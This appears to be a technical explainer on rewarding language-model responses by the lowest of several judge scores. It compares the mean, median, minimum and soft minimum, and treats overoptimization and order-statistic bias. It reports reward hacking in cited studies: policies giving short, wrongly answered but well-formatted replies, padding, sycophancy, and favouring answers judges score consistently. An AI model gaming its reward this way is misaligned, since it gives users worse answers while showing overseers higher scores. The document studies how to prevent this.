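# Worst-case reward aggregation over noisy automated judges

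## What does it mean to reward a response by its lowest judge score?

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a very large corpus. In the next stage, post-training, the model writes responses to prompts, and a training algorithm adjusts it toward the responses that score well. The model being trained is the *policy*, anything that grades its responses automatically is a *judge*, and the number the algorithm receives is the *reward*. The reward is just the judge's score when there is only one judge, but when there are several, an *aggregation rule* has to turn their scores into one number.

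*Minimum aggregation*, also called worst-case optimization, uses the lowest judge score as the reward. This guards against bad responses that fool one judge, because they still get a low reward if another judge scores them low. But if one judge mistakenly gives a good response a low score, that response also gets a low reward.

### Three kinds of judge

A rule-based check is a short program that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem matches a known solution, or runs code against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, describes a rule-based reward for mathematics, coding and logic that adds one term for a correct answer and one for the required format, weighted equally.

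Most tasks have no answer key. A *reward model* is a network that learns to give responses a numerical score. It learns from preference data, usually pairs of responses with the better one labeled. DeepSeek's reward model for helpfulness learned from 66,000 such pairs. The company did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

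The third kind of judge is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. It receives the prompt, the response and often a rubric (a list of criteria), and returns a rating or a verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) had such judges rate answers to medical and scientific questions from 1 to 5. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that rubrics allow reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks but make it depend strongly on the quality of the grader.

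### From a score to a training signal

The simplest way to use a reward is *best-of-n*, which means sampling n responses to a prompt and keeping the one with the highest reward. The policy itself does not change, so all the optimization pressure comes from n. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) uses values of n up to 12,500.

Reinforcement learning does change the policy. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question the policy writes a group of responses, and each response gets a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

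advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes a response more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 responses, *DeepSeek-R1* groups of 16, and Liu and colleagues groups of 8. A response whose reward equals the group mean has an advantage of zero and contributes nothing to the update. Adding the same constant to every reward in the group does not change the advantages. Because each advantage depends on how a response's reward compares with the others for the same prompt, a grading mistake on one response shifts the advantages of all of them.

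### Overoptimization

A judge's score approximates what the developer cares about, and optimizing hard against it exploits the judge's errors. The result is *overoptimization*, in which the judged score keeps rising while true quality falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning among the usual forms of overoptimization.

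The standard measurement comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human, trained smaller proxies on its preferences, and optimized against the proxies. The gold score rose and then fell, under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. For best-of-n the curve followed

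gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original, and α and β depend on the proxy. This is a parabola with its peak at d = α/2β. The authors chose the formula on data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Noise alone does not produce that fall in the simplest case, where the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Picking high scorers partly picks lucky noise, so if quality and noise have equal variance, a response that scores 4 points above average is, in expectation, only 2 points better than average. Stronger selection still raises expected quality, but by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues concluded that the decline they measured requires noise with a different distribution, or another mechanism.

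The simple picture still describes the gains well. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and found that optimizing a reward behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws based on noisy feedback.

### Four rules and five judges

Suppose the policy writes two responses to the same prompt, A and B, and five judges score each from 0 to 10. Five is a realistic number because Coste and colleagues used five reward models by default, and *EvoLM* (2026) tested a panel of five small language models.

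- Response A receives 8, 7, 8, 7 and 3.
- Response B receives 6, 6, 7, 6 and 6.

| Rule | Reward for A | Reward for B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.6 | 6.2 | A |
| Median (middle score) | 7 | 6 | A |
| Minimum | 3 | 6 | B |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 4.88 | 6.12 | B |

The *binding judge* is the one whose score is lowest and therefore sets the reward. For A, this is the fifth judge, and the other four could have given any score from 3 to 10 without changing the reward.

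The last row is a disagreement penalty, which Coste and colleagues call uncertainty-weighted optimization. It subtracts the variance of the scores, multiplied by a coefficient λ, from their mean. In their best-of-n experiments λ = 0.5 worked best, but the right value depends on the scoring scale because variance is in squared units. If the same judges scored from 0 to 1, A would get 0.66 − 0.017 and the penalty would hardly matter. A large λ can make the penalty too strong. At λ = 2 response A gets −0.28, lower than any judge's score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, regard such a result as pessimism that no weighting of the judges can justify.

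The same paper places the mean and the minimum at two ends of one formula:

reward = −β log(average of e^(−score/β))

Here β sets how much extra weight the rule gives to low scores. As β grows the formula approaches the mean, and as β shrinks toward zero it approaches the minimum. For A it gives 6.20 at β = 5, 4.56 at β = 1 and 3.16 at β = 0.1. The variance penalty approximates this formula, and is exact when the scores follow a normal distribution. The minimum is therefore the most cautious setting, and larger values of β give milder caution.

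In best-of-n with these two candidates, the choice of rule only determines which response is kept. In GRPO, it can also change the advantages of the other responses in the group. If the group also includes C, which every judge scores 5, and D, which every judge scores 6, the median gives A, B, C and D rewards of 7, 6, 5 and 6, and advantages of +1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The minimum gives them rewards of 3, 6, 5 and 6, and advantages of −1.63, +0.82, 0 and +0.82. Because of one low score, training now discourages A instead of reinforcing it. The same score also raises C, which every other judge ranks last, from a clear penalty to neutral.

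### With pass/fail judges, the minimum means "all must approve"

Many judges return only a pass or a fail, which can be coded as 1 or 0. The minimum is then 1 only if every judge passes the response, so it is a unanimity rule, and it equals the product of the verdicts. If 5 is the pass mark, A's verdicts are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.8, their median is 1, and their minimum is 0. With an odd number of judges, the median is the majority vote.

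Such a rule reduces *false acceptances*, in which a bad response passes, but increases *false rejections*, in which a good one fails. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested the unanimous rule on 492 queries, using every possible committee drawn from six language-model judges. In committees of four and five, false acceptances became rare, but a smaller share of good items passed, since "every extra judge is another chance to veto".

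A voting rule can require more agreement than a majority but less than unanimity. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) had 14 language models vote on whether outputs were valid and rejected an output if at least four objected. The largest error across six generators was 2.8% under that rule (after repairs to the data), compared with 14.8% for a simple majority. A four-vote veto is equivalent to using the fourth-lowest verdict as the reward. Statisticians call the value at a given rank in a sorted sample an *order statistic*, and the minimum is the first one.

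### What a judge's score contains

Whether the 3 for response A is a warning or a blunder depends on where it came from. A simple model, close to the one that Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use, splits the score of judge j into four parts:

sⱼ = q + bⱼ + c + uⱼ

- q is the true quality of the response.
- bⱼ is the judge's *offset*, a constant amount by which it scores higher or lower than the others.
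- c is the *shared error*, which changes from response to response but hits all the judges alike.
- uⱼ is the *random error*, which varies unpredictably, averages to zero and is independent from judge to judge.

Suppose A has a true quality of 7 and B has a true quality of 6, with no shared error. The fifth judge is harsh, with an offset of −1, and the others have offsets of zero. The score of 3 for A is then 7 − 1 − 3, where the −1 is the judge's harshness and the −3 is random error. Using the minimum score ranks A below B, even though A is the better response.

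Averaging over J judges divides the variance of the random error by J. It also cancels the judges' offsets when two responses are compared. For example, the fifth judge's harshness lowers A and B by the same 0.2. Under the minimum, the offsets may not cancel, because they help determine which judge's score is lowest. A reward model's offset can be arbitrary. Gao and colleagues note that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, so they recentered each model before comparing scores. The formula also assumes that the judges share a unit, and judges on real panels often don't. In *EvoLM*, averaging five differently calibrated judges scrambled the ranking of responses.

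Suppose instead that A's true quality is 5 and the judges share an error, because a persuasive false citation adds 2 points to every score. A's scores are still 8, 7, 8, 7 and 3, and the judges disagree exactly as much as before. But B is now the better response, so choosing by the minimum gives the right answer, while choosing by the mean or median does not. Afrin and Shihab prove that, in general, if true quality falls and shared error rises by the same amount, every score stays the same. Shared error therefore can't be detected from the scores alone, and detecting it requires evidence from outside the panel.

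### Many judges or many criteria

So far, all five judges have been estimating the same quantity. *RoPoLL* (2026) calls such a panel a jury, which it defines as several language-model judges that share a rubric but use different underlying models. In a jury, a lone low score is probably an error. If A deserved its 3, the other four judges would all have scored it 4 or 5 points too high, which would rarely happen if their errors were independent. It could happen if those four shared a large error, and taking the minimum guards against that case.

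Suppose instead that the five judges score accuracy, clarity, tone, completeness and safety, respectively. A's scores of 8, 7, 8, 7 and 3 no longer contradict one another, because a response can be clear and polite but dangerous. There are now five true qualities instead of one, and the developer may well want the reward to follow the worst of them, since the mean lets good tone offset poor safety.

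A policy trained on a sum of rewards can raise its total by sacrificing one of them. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the plain sum of three rewards, for a correct answer, correct format and suitable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy dropped from 0.258 to 0.090. The policy had learned to write short, correctly formatted, wrong answers. Such an answer scores 0 for correctness and 1 each for format and length, so it earns two of three possible points under the sum but zero under the minimum.

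*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same problem in medical advice. Training on a weighted sum of rubric criteria raised a 4-billion-parameter model's rubric coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria written by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The paper then grouped the rubric criteria and counted a group only if the response met every criterion in it, which is the same as taking the minimum of the pass/fail verdicts. This recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria.

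Grouping criteria so that a response is rewarded only if it meets all of them creates the strongest incentive to improve on the weakest one. Suppose a response meets two easy criteria with probability 0.9 each and a hard one with probability 0.2, independently. Under an equal-weight sum, a small increase in any of the three probabilities raises the expected reward by the same amount. If all three criteria must hold, the gain from improving on one is proportional to the probability that the other two hold, which is 0.81 for the hard criterion and 0.18 for either easy one. This incentive is only as reliable as the verdicts, because each criterion still has a fallible judge and one false rejection removes the reward for the whole group.

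A single system can combine scores differently across judges and across criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses several frontier models to produce reference grades for training its own grading model. Each model scores every criterion, and the median is kept to reduce the noise of any one grader. Across criteria, a response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, regardless of its other scores.

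## Why take the minimum at all?

If at least one judge on a panel does not score a response above its true quality, the minimum score cannot be above the true quality either, however wrong the other judges are. That judge can be a different one for each response, so a panel can have this protection even if every member is easy to fool in some way. Coste and colleagues gave this argument for reward models, and it is the main reason for taking the minimum.

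Unlike the minimum, the mean doesn't protect against a trick that inflates only one judge's score. Suppose a response deserves a 4, four judges give it a 4, and a trick gets a 10 from the fifth. The minimum is 4, but the mean is 5.2. If the fifth judge is a reward model with no top score, the policy can keep raising the mean by one point for every 5 points it adds to that judge's score.

The k-th lowest score does not overrate a response if at least k judges do not overrate it. With five judges, the minimum therefore needs one such judge and the median needs three. But the minimum underrates a response if any of the five judges does, while the median does so only if at least three do.

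Optimization makes overrating more likely, because it selects responses partly for the errors in their scores. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for best-of-n selection by mean score. If the error in the mean score has variance v and tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overrating of the chosen response is at most √(2v log n), plus any constant offset. For five judges with independent errors of standard deviation 1, v is 0.2, and the bound is 1.4 points at n = 100 and 1.9 points at n = 10,000. The one-honest-judge argument holds however the errors are distributed, as long as at least one judge is honest about the winning response. But a strong enough search may find a response that every judge overrates.

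### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee only limits overrating. In the earlier example, A and B had true qualities of 7 and 6 and lowest scores of 3 and 6. The guarantee holds for both responses, yet the minimum prefers B. A policy that moves from A to B raises its reward from 3 to 6 while true quality falls from 7 to 6, which is overoptimization by the usual definition. With one honest judge, taking the minimum ensures only that true quality cannot end up below the reward. This is weaker than the claim by Coste and colleagues that it helps ensure that optimization will not lead to overoptimization.

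A panel can also fail the guarantee and still rank responses perfectly, for example if every judge scores every response 3 points too high. This constant offset increases overrating but not *regret*, the quality lost by not choosing the best candidate, so Afrin and Shihab treat the two separately.

If at least one judge does not overrate the chosen candidate, the regret from taking the minimum is at most q\* − m\*, where q\* is the best candidate's quality and m\* is its lowest score. This bound is the amount by which the lowest score underrates the best candidate. It holds because the rule chooses the candidate whose lowest score is highest, so the chosen candidate's lowest score is at least m\*. Its quality is at least as high as that score, since one judge did not overrate it. For A and B, the regret is 1 and the bound is 4.

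*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves a more general result of this kind for offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns from a fixed dataset without collecting more. Apart from imperfect optimization, a learned policy loses value when its estimates are too high for the actions it chooses or too low for the actions the best policy would choose. Subtracting a large enough penalty for uncertainty removes the loss from overestimation. The loss from underestimation remains, and the paper proves that no method can eliminate it for a standard class of problems.

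Pessimism is not always the best policy even in that setting. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, studied the choice of one option from past data, where option i has nᵢ observations. Their rules pick the option with the highest value of

sample mean + α/√nᵢ

A rule with negative α is pessimistic because it penalizes options with few observations, one with positive α is optimistic, and one with α = 0 ignores the uncertainty. Within a certain range of α, all these rules have the same worst-case regret up to a logarithmic factor, but their performance differs from case to case. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has many observations. It fails if only bad options have many observations, because it prefers a well-measured bad option to an uncertain good one.

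The first situation is more common if chance determines which options have many observations. With ten options, the pessimistic rule then has a better regret bound than the optimistic one at least 90% of the time. Xiao and colleagues could justify pessimism as optimal only by judging regret relative to how hard the best option's value is to estimate. By analogy, the minimum should work well if the judges agree about some good response, and badly if they disagree about the best responses.

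### An adversary who reweights the judges

Hahami and colleagues reach the minimum by a different route, which also shows what lies between it and the mean. They imagine an adversary who wants the reward to be low and can change how much weight each judge gets. Each of K judges starts with weight pⱼ = 1/K, and the adversary replaces these weights with new ones, Qⱼ. The change has a cost, which is β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the old. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

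effective reward = minimum over Q of [Σ Qⱼrⱼ + β Σ Qⱼ log(Qⱼ/pⱼ)]

Here rⱼ is judge j's score. The solution takes four steps.

1. The weights must add up to 1, so attach a multiplier ν to that condition and set the derivative with respect to each Qⱼ to zero. This gives rⱼ + β(log(Qⱼ/pⱼ) + 1) − ν = 0.
2. Solve for the weights. The result is Qⱼ = pⱼe^(−rⱼ/β)/C, where C = Σ pⱼe^(−rⱼ/β) makes them add up to 1. The lower a judge's score, the more its weight grows.
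3. Take logarithms and multiply by β, which gives β log(Qⱼ/pⱼ) = −rⱼ − β log C.
4. Substitute this into the effective reward. Each rⱼ cancels, and only −β log C is left.

Because the original weights are equal, C is just the average of e^(−r/β) over the panel. So

effective reward = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

This is the earlier formula, which ranges from the mean to the minimum. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also derives it, for choosing among responses when people's preferences differ.

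The effective reward can never exceed the mean, since the adversary can always leave the weights unchanged and incur no penalty. If β is very large, the penalty keeps the weights almost unchanged, and the effective reward is close to the mean. For small β, suppose that m of the K judges share the lowest score. The adversary moves nearly all the weight to them, and the effective reward is close to the lowest score plus β log(K/m). As β goes to zero, the extra term vanishes and the effective reward approaches the minimum.

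Hahami and colleagues illustrate this with ten judges, eight of which score a suspicious response high and two of which score it low. Suppose the high score is 2 and the low score is −2.

| β | Weight on the two low judges | Average score at the new weights | Cost to the adversary | Effective reward | Variance-penalty formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (mean) | 20% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
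| 10 | 27% | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 93% | −1.73 | 1.27 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.2 | over 99.9% | −2.00 | 0.32 | −1.68 | −5.20 |
| Near 0 (minimum) | 100% | −2.00 | 0 | −2.00 | falls without limit |

The pessimism comes from assuming an adversary, since uncertainty alone does not imply it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an adversary, which computes the probability that a response is optimal by averaging over the uncertainty about its reward. Its formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], differs only in its signs, and the result is never below the mean. At β = 1, it gives the ten-judge response 1.78 instead of −0.46. A developer who takes the minimum is therefore assuming that something will exploit the judges' errors, and overoptimization is a reason to assume this.

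### The soft minimum and the variance penalty

For intermediate values of β, the formula is a *soft minimum*. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026) uses it as a training reward, with 5 to 17 criteria per prompt and a language model judging each criterion. It standardizes each criterion's scores within the group of responses to put the criteria on comparable scales. During training it lowers β from 2 to 0.5, which moves the rule from near the mean toward the minimum. On HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, the best checkpoints of a 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.254 with the soft minimum, 0.243 with the minimum and 0.207 with the mean. The gap between the soft minimum and the minimum is smaller than the variation between training runs.

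The adversary's weights also measure each judge's influence on the soft minimum. If judge j's score rises slightly, the soft minimum rises by Qⱼ times as much. In the ten-judge example at β = 1, each low judge has about 47% of the influence and each high judge has less than 1%. So the soft minimum rewards improvement on several weak criteria at once, while the minimum rewards improvement only on the weakest.

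The variance penalty comes from expanding the effective reward in powers of 1/β:

mean − variance/(2β) + (third central moment)/(6β²) − …

Keeping only the first two terms gives the penalty, with λ = 1/(2β). This approximation is exact when scores are normally distributed, but the scores in the example are far from normal, with a cluster at 2 and a small group well below it. This hardly matters at β = 10. At β = 1, the approximation is less pessimistic than the exact formula (−0.08 against −0.46). Once β is under 0.4, it falls below the lowest judge score, −2, and at β = 0.2 it gives −5.2.

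Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance formula as the default for small panels because estimates of the higher terms are poor. But the variance estimate is also poor, with a typical relative error of about 71% for five judges, assuming normally distributed scores.

They also suggest avoiding the need to tune λ by setting β to the coefficient of the KL penalty that reinforcement learning from human feedback usually includes to keep the policy close to the original model. They acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and need not be equal. The resulting λ can be extreme. Coste and colleagues trained policies with a KL coefficient of 0.01, which would make λ equal to 50, a hundred times the value that worked best in their best-of-n experiments.

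A different cost for the adversary gives a penalty that is easier to scale. Zou and colleagues show that if the adversary has a fixed budget ρ, measured by chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence, the worst-case average is

mean − √ρ × standard deviation

Unlike the variance penalty, this penalty does not change in strength with the scoring scale. Its formula, too, is valid only over a limited range. In the ten-judge example, it is exact up to √ρ = 2, where it reaches −2 because the two low judges have all the weight. For larger √ρ, it also falls below every judge's score.

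### What the minimum assumes

Taking the minimum corresponds to letting an adversary weight the judges however it likes. Hahami and colleagues consider this appropriate if the developer expects the reward model to be arbitrarily wrong in some direction. But the adversary can only reweight the scores the judges gave, so if all ten judges overrate a response, every weighting overrates it, including the minimum.

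Taking the minimum also assumes that low scores are right. Suppose that in the ten-judge example either the two low judges are right and the true quality is −2, or the other eight are right and it is 2. The mean equals the expected quality if the low judges have a 20% chance of being right, which is their share of the panel. For the soft minimum at β = 1, that chance must be 62%, and for the minimum it must be 100%. The variance penalty at β = 0.2 would require an impossible 180%.

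If each judge's score is an independent, noisy estimate of the same quality, a *lower confidence bound* is a milder form of caution than the minimum. It is a value that the true mean exceeds with high probability. In the version that Zou and colleagues use, the main penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of their number. More judges make the estimate more certain, so the penalty shrinks, roughly halving when the number of judges quadruples. Adding a judge can lower the minimum, however, but never raise it. This makes sense if each new judge might catch a fault that the others missed, but not if it only adds another noisy estimate.

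Montero and colleagues tested what happens when the low scores are unreliable. They took the criterion that a 3-billion-parameter model usually found hardest and randomly flipped its verdicts half of the time, making them as uninformative as a coin toss. This criterion's influence rose from 0.92 to 2.10 times an equal share under the minimum, but only from 1.01 to 1.19 times under the soft minimum. Neither rule can detect an unreliable judge, but the soft minimum gives one less influence. The corruption had no detectable effect on the trained models' HealthBench scores, which changed by less than 0.01. This is mildly reassuring, though the test covered only one corrupted criterion at a time and one small model.

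### Where the idea came from

Planning for the worst case is the basis of *robust optimization*, a branch of applied mathematics. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (2015) traces the field's first published study to Soyster in 1973. The user specifies an *uncertainty set* of values that the uncertain quantities might take, instead of assigning them probabilities, and then looks for the decision whose worst outcome within the set is best. Such decisions need not be very cautious. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) notes that they are often similar to those that probabilistic methods produce.

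How cautious a worst-case method is depends partly on the size of the set it considers, which the user controls. With minimum aggregation, the user has less control because the set consists of whatever scores the judges return, and one very low score is enough to extend it.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed combining several rewards, by averaging, taking the minimum or using quantiles, to make them harder to exploit. It warned that some bad behavior might still affect all the rewards in a correlated way. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen, 2020) applied the worst case to the beliefs of an idealized agent, which considers a set of world models and maximizes the reward it expects under the worst of them. A single parameter controls how pessimistic the agent is by changing the size of the set. Because pessimism discourages exploration, the agent can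 defer to a mentor, such as a human.

Researchers in reinforcement learning adopted the minimum to counter a bias in predicted rewards. Many algorithms train a *critic*, a network that predicts how much reward will follow from an action, partly on its own predictions for later steps. The policy prefers actions with high predictions, so it tends to pick ones the critic overrates, and training then spreads the overestimates to predictions for earlier steps. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) trained two critics and used the lower prediction as the training target. This can underestimate reward, but they considered that far preferable because the policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors do not spread in the same way.

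Only part of this reasoning applies to a panel of judges. A policy can exploit a judge that overrates its responses, but one judge's score is not normally another judge's training target, so overestimates do not build up through the panel as they do through a critic. Fujimoto and colleagues also noticed a side effect that does apply to panels. The expected minimum of several noisy estimates falls as the noise grows, so taking the minimum favors options whose estimates are less noisy. They considered this a benefit because it made policy updates safer.

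In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) apply the worst case to language models without training separate reward models. They split the preference data into equal parts, train one policy on each, and favor responses to which every policy gives a reasonably high probability. They prove that, when the numbers of prompts and responses are finite, the resulting policy competes with any policy whose responses the data cover well. In their analysis, the best ensemble size is the smallest that still guarantees pessimism.

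## What does the minimum do to random judge errors?

The lowest of several noisy scores is, on average, below the true quality, even if every judge is right on average. Suppose N judges with no offsets and no shared error score a response of quality q. Judge j's score is q + uⱼ, where the random errors uⱼ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The minimum score is then q plus the lowest of the N errors. With five judges, the lowest error is positive only if all five are, which happens for one response in 32.

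### The size of the bias

For two judges, the average shortfall follows from a simple identity. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the gap between them:

min(u₁, u₂) = (u₁ + u₂)/2 − |u₁ − u₂|/2

1. The average of the two errors is zero in expectation.
2. The difference u₁ − u₂ is normal with standard deviation √2σ, because the variances of independent errors add.
3. The average size of such a variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The average gap is therefore 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ.
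4. Half of that is 0.56σ, which is how far the minimum of two judges falls below the truth on average.

With three judges, the distance from the lowest score to the highest is half the sum of the three pairwise gaps, so it averages 3σ/√π, or 1.69σ. Normal errors are symmetric, so the lowest score is on average half that distance below the truth, or 0.85σ. *Mean Width of a Regular Simplex* (2011) lists exact values of the average distance for up to six draws. For five judges it is 2.325σ, so the lowest score is on average 1.16σ below the truth.

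Larger panels need numerical integration. All N errors exceed xσ with probability [1 − Φ(x)]^N, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. This determines the distribution of the lowest error, and its average is

σN ∫ x φ(x) [1 − Φ(x)]^(N−1) dx

where φ is the standard normal density and the integral runs over all x. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the corresponding integral for any rank. Statisticians have had these values for a long time. Teichroew (1956), in *Tables of Expected Values of Order Statistics and Products of Order Statistics*, covered samples of up to 20 and credited Godwin with earlier tables for up to ten.

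| Judges | Average shortfall of the minimum | Variance of the minimum | Variance of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 0.68σ² | 0.50σ² |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.56σ² | 0.33σ² |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 0.45σ² | 0.20σ² |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 0.34σ² | 0.10σ² |

For ranking responses, the variance matters more than the shortfall. The minimum of ten judges is about as noisy as the mean of three. If one response is better than another by σ, a single judge ranks the two correctly 76% of the time, the minimum of five judges 86%, and the mean of the same five 94%. Taking the minimum therefore reduces random error compared with using one judge, but it discards much of the information from the other judges.

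The extra variance is nearly all on the low side. The minimum of five judges overrates a response by more than σ about one time in 10,000, compared with about one in 80 for the mean. It underrates a response by more than 2σ about 11% of the time, which the mean almost never does.

### When the shift matters

A shortfall that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels in both best-of-n and GRPO.

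The minimum's downward bias does not cancel when rewards are compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer keeps a response as training data only if its reward is at least 6, and each judge's random error has a standard deviation (σ) of 1 point. A response of quality 7 passes 84% of the time with one judge and 99% of the time with the mean of five. Under the minimum, all five judges must give it at least 6, which happens 42% of the time, and with ten judges the pass rate falls to 18%.

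A fixed reward for declining to answer causes a similar problem. Suppose declining always earns 6, while the model's answers have a quality of 7 and σ is again 1. Under the mean, answering earns 7 on average, so the model learns to answer. Under the minimum of three judges, answering earns 6.15 on average, still more than declining. Adding a fourth judge lowers this to 5.97, so the model now earns more by declining, even though its answers are as good as before. The developer can correct for this by lowering the reward for declining, but that requires knowing σ and repeating the correction whenever the panel changes.

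The shortfall also does not cancel out if the judges' scores are noisier for some responses than for others. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 points, but the five judges' errors have a standard deviation of 2 for A and 1 for B. The average shortfall is 2.33 for A and 1.16 for B, so A's reward is on average 0.66 lower than B's. A wins about a third of the comparisons under the minimum, compared with 69% under the mean. A would have to be better by 1.16 points for the two responses to have equal average rewards under the minimum.

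This is the preference for less noisy options that Fujimoto and colleagues noticed in their critics. In language-model training, a policy can raise its reward by writing responses that the judges score more consistently, even if the responses are no better. With five judges, reducing σ by 1 point raises the expected reward as much as improving quality by 1.16 points. With ten judges, the equivalent improvement is 1.54 points. If judges disagree more about unusual or difficult answers, the policy learns to avoid those answers.

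### Picking the best of several responses

Choosing the response with the highest reward has the opposite effect, because it favors responses whose errors happened to raise their reward. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) works out how the two effects combine. Its method, like the two critics of Fujimoto and colleagues, counters overestimation of future rewards. It keeps N estimates for each of M options, uses the lowest estimate for each option, and then takes the highest of these M values.

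Their theorem assumes that all the options are equally good and that the errors are independent and uniform, meaning that every value between −τ and τ is equally likely. Without their factor for discounting future rewards, the average error in the winning estimate is

bias = τ(1 − 2t)

where

t = M/(M + 1/N) × (M − 1)/(M − 1 + 1/N) × … × 1/(1 + 1/N)

Here t is the average gap between the winner's error and the highest possible error, τ, as a fraction of the whole error range. With one estimate per option, t is 1/(M + 1), and the bias is positive if there are at least two options. As N grows, t approaches 1 and the bias approaches −τ.

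The same formula applies to best-of-n with M responses and N judges. It gives the following biases, as multiples of τ.

| Judges | One response | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.78 | +0.97 |
| 2 | −0.33 | +0.40 | +0.78 |
| 3 | −0.50 | +0.13 | +0.56 |
| 5 | −0.67 | −0.19 | +0.20 |
| 10 | −0.82 | −0.54 | −0.25 |

With five judges, the minimum score on average underestimates the quality of the top-scoring response among 8 but overestimates it among 64. A panel large enough to avoid overestimation when selecting from a few responses can therefore be too small when selecting from many. As judges are added, the bias switches from overestimation to underestimation between three and four judges for 8 responses, and between six and seven for 64.

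Wang, Lin and Zhang (2023), in *Adaptive Ensemble Q-learning*, extended the analysis to estimates whose errors differ in size. In one example, with error ranges of 0.5 and 0.4, their bounds guarantee overestimation for fewer than four estimates and underestimation for more than nine. These thresholds depend on the error sizes, which change during training. Wang and colleagues therefore concluded that no fixed number of estimates keeps the bias near zero, and their method adjusts the number as training proceeds.

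A negative bias can help when the noisy options are worse than the alternative, though it can hurt when they are better. Lan and colleagues tested an agent that chose between a guaranteed reward of zero and a state with eight very noisy actions. When the noisy actions were slightly better than zero on average, ordinary Q-learning, which overestimates, learned the right choice fastest, while Double Q-learning, which underestimates, settled on a worse policy. When the noisy actions were slightly worse than zero, Double Q-learning was fastest, followed by the minimum over many estimates.

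### The shape of the errors decides

With uniform errors, the minimum can be less noisy than the mean. Lan and colleagues show that its variance is

4Nτ² / [(N + 1)²(N + 2)]

The mean of N such errors has a variance of τ²/(3N). The variance of the minimum is 19% higher at five judges and 2% higher at seven, but 5% lower at eight and 17% lower at ten. (Lan and colleagues derive the same crossover for a different comparison, between the minimum of N estimates that share the data and a single estimate that uses all of it.)

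If judge errors are uniform, no judge can be wrong by more than τ, so with many judges the lowest score is almost always close to q − τ, where q is the response's true quality. The minimum is then badly biased but very consistent, which makes it good for comparing responses if τ is the same for all of them.

Normal errors have no lower limit, so an additional judge can always produce a new low. According to *orderStatMoments* (2026), a software paper on order statistics, the typical spread of the minimum across N judges shrinks in proportion to 1/N for uniform errors but only to 1/√(log N) for normal ones. The spread of the mean shrinks at an intermediate rate, in proportion to 1/√N. For heavy-tailed errors, where extreme values are more common than under a normal distribution, the spread of the minimum grows as judges are added.

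Rare blunders have a similar effect on panels of realistic size. Suppose each judge is exactly right 95% of the time and scores a response 5 points too low the other 5%. With five judges, at least one blunders on 23% of responses, and with ten judges, at least one blunders on 40%. The variance of the minimum rises from 1.2 with one judge to 4.4 with five and 6.0 with ten, while the variance of the mean falls from 1.2 to 0.24 and 0.12.

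A scoring scale that stops at zero does not remove the problem. An error can still lower a score all the way to zero, so better responses can lose more points, and a response that deserves a 9 can lose all nine.

### When every judge must approve

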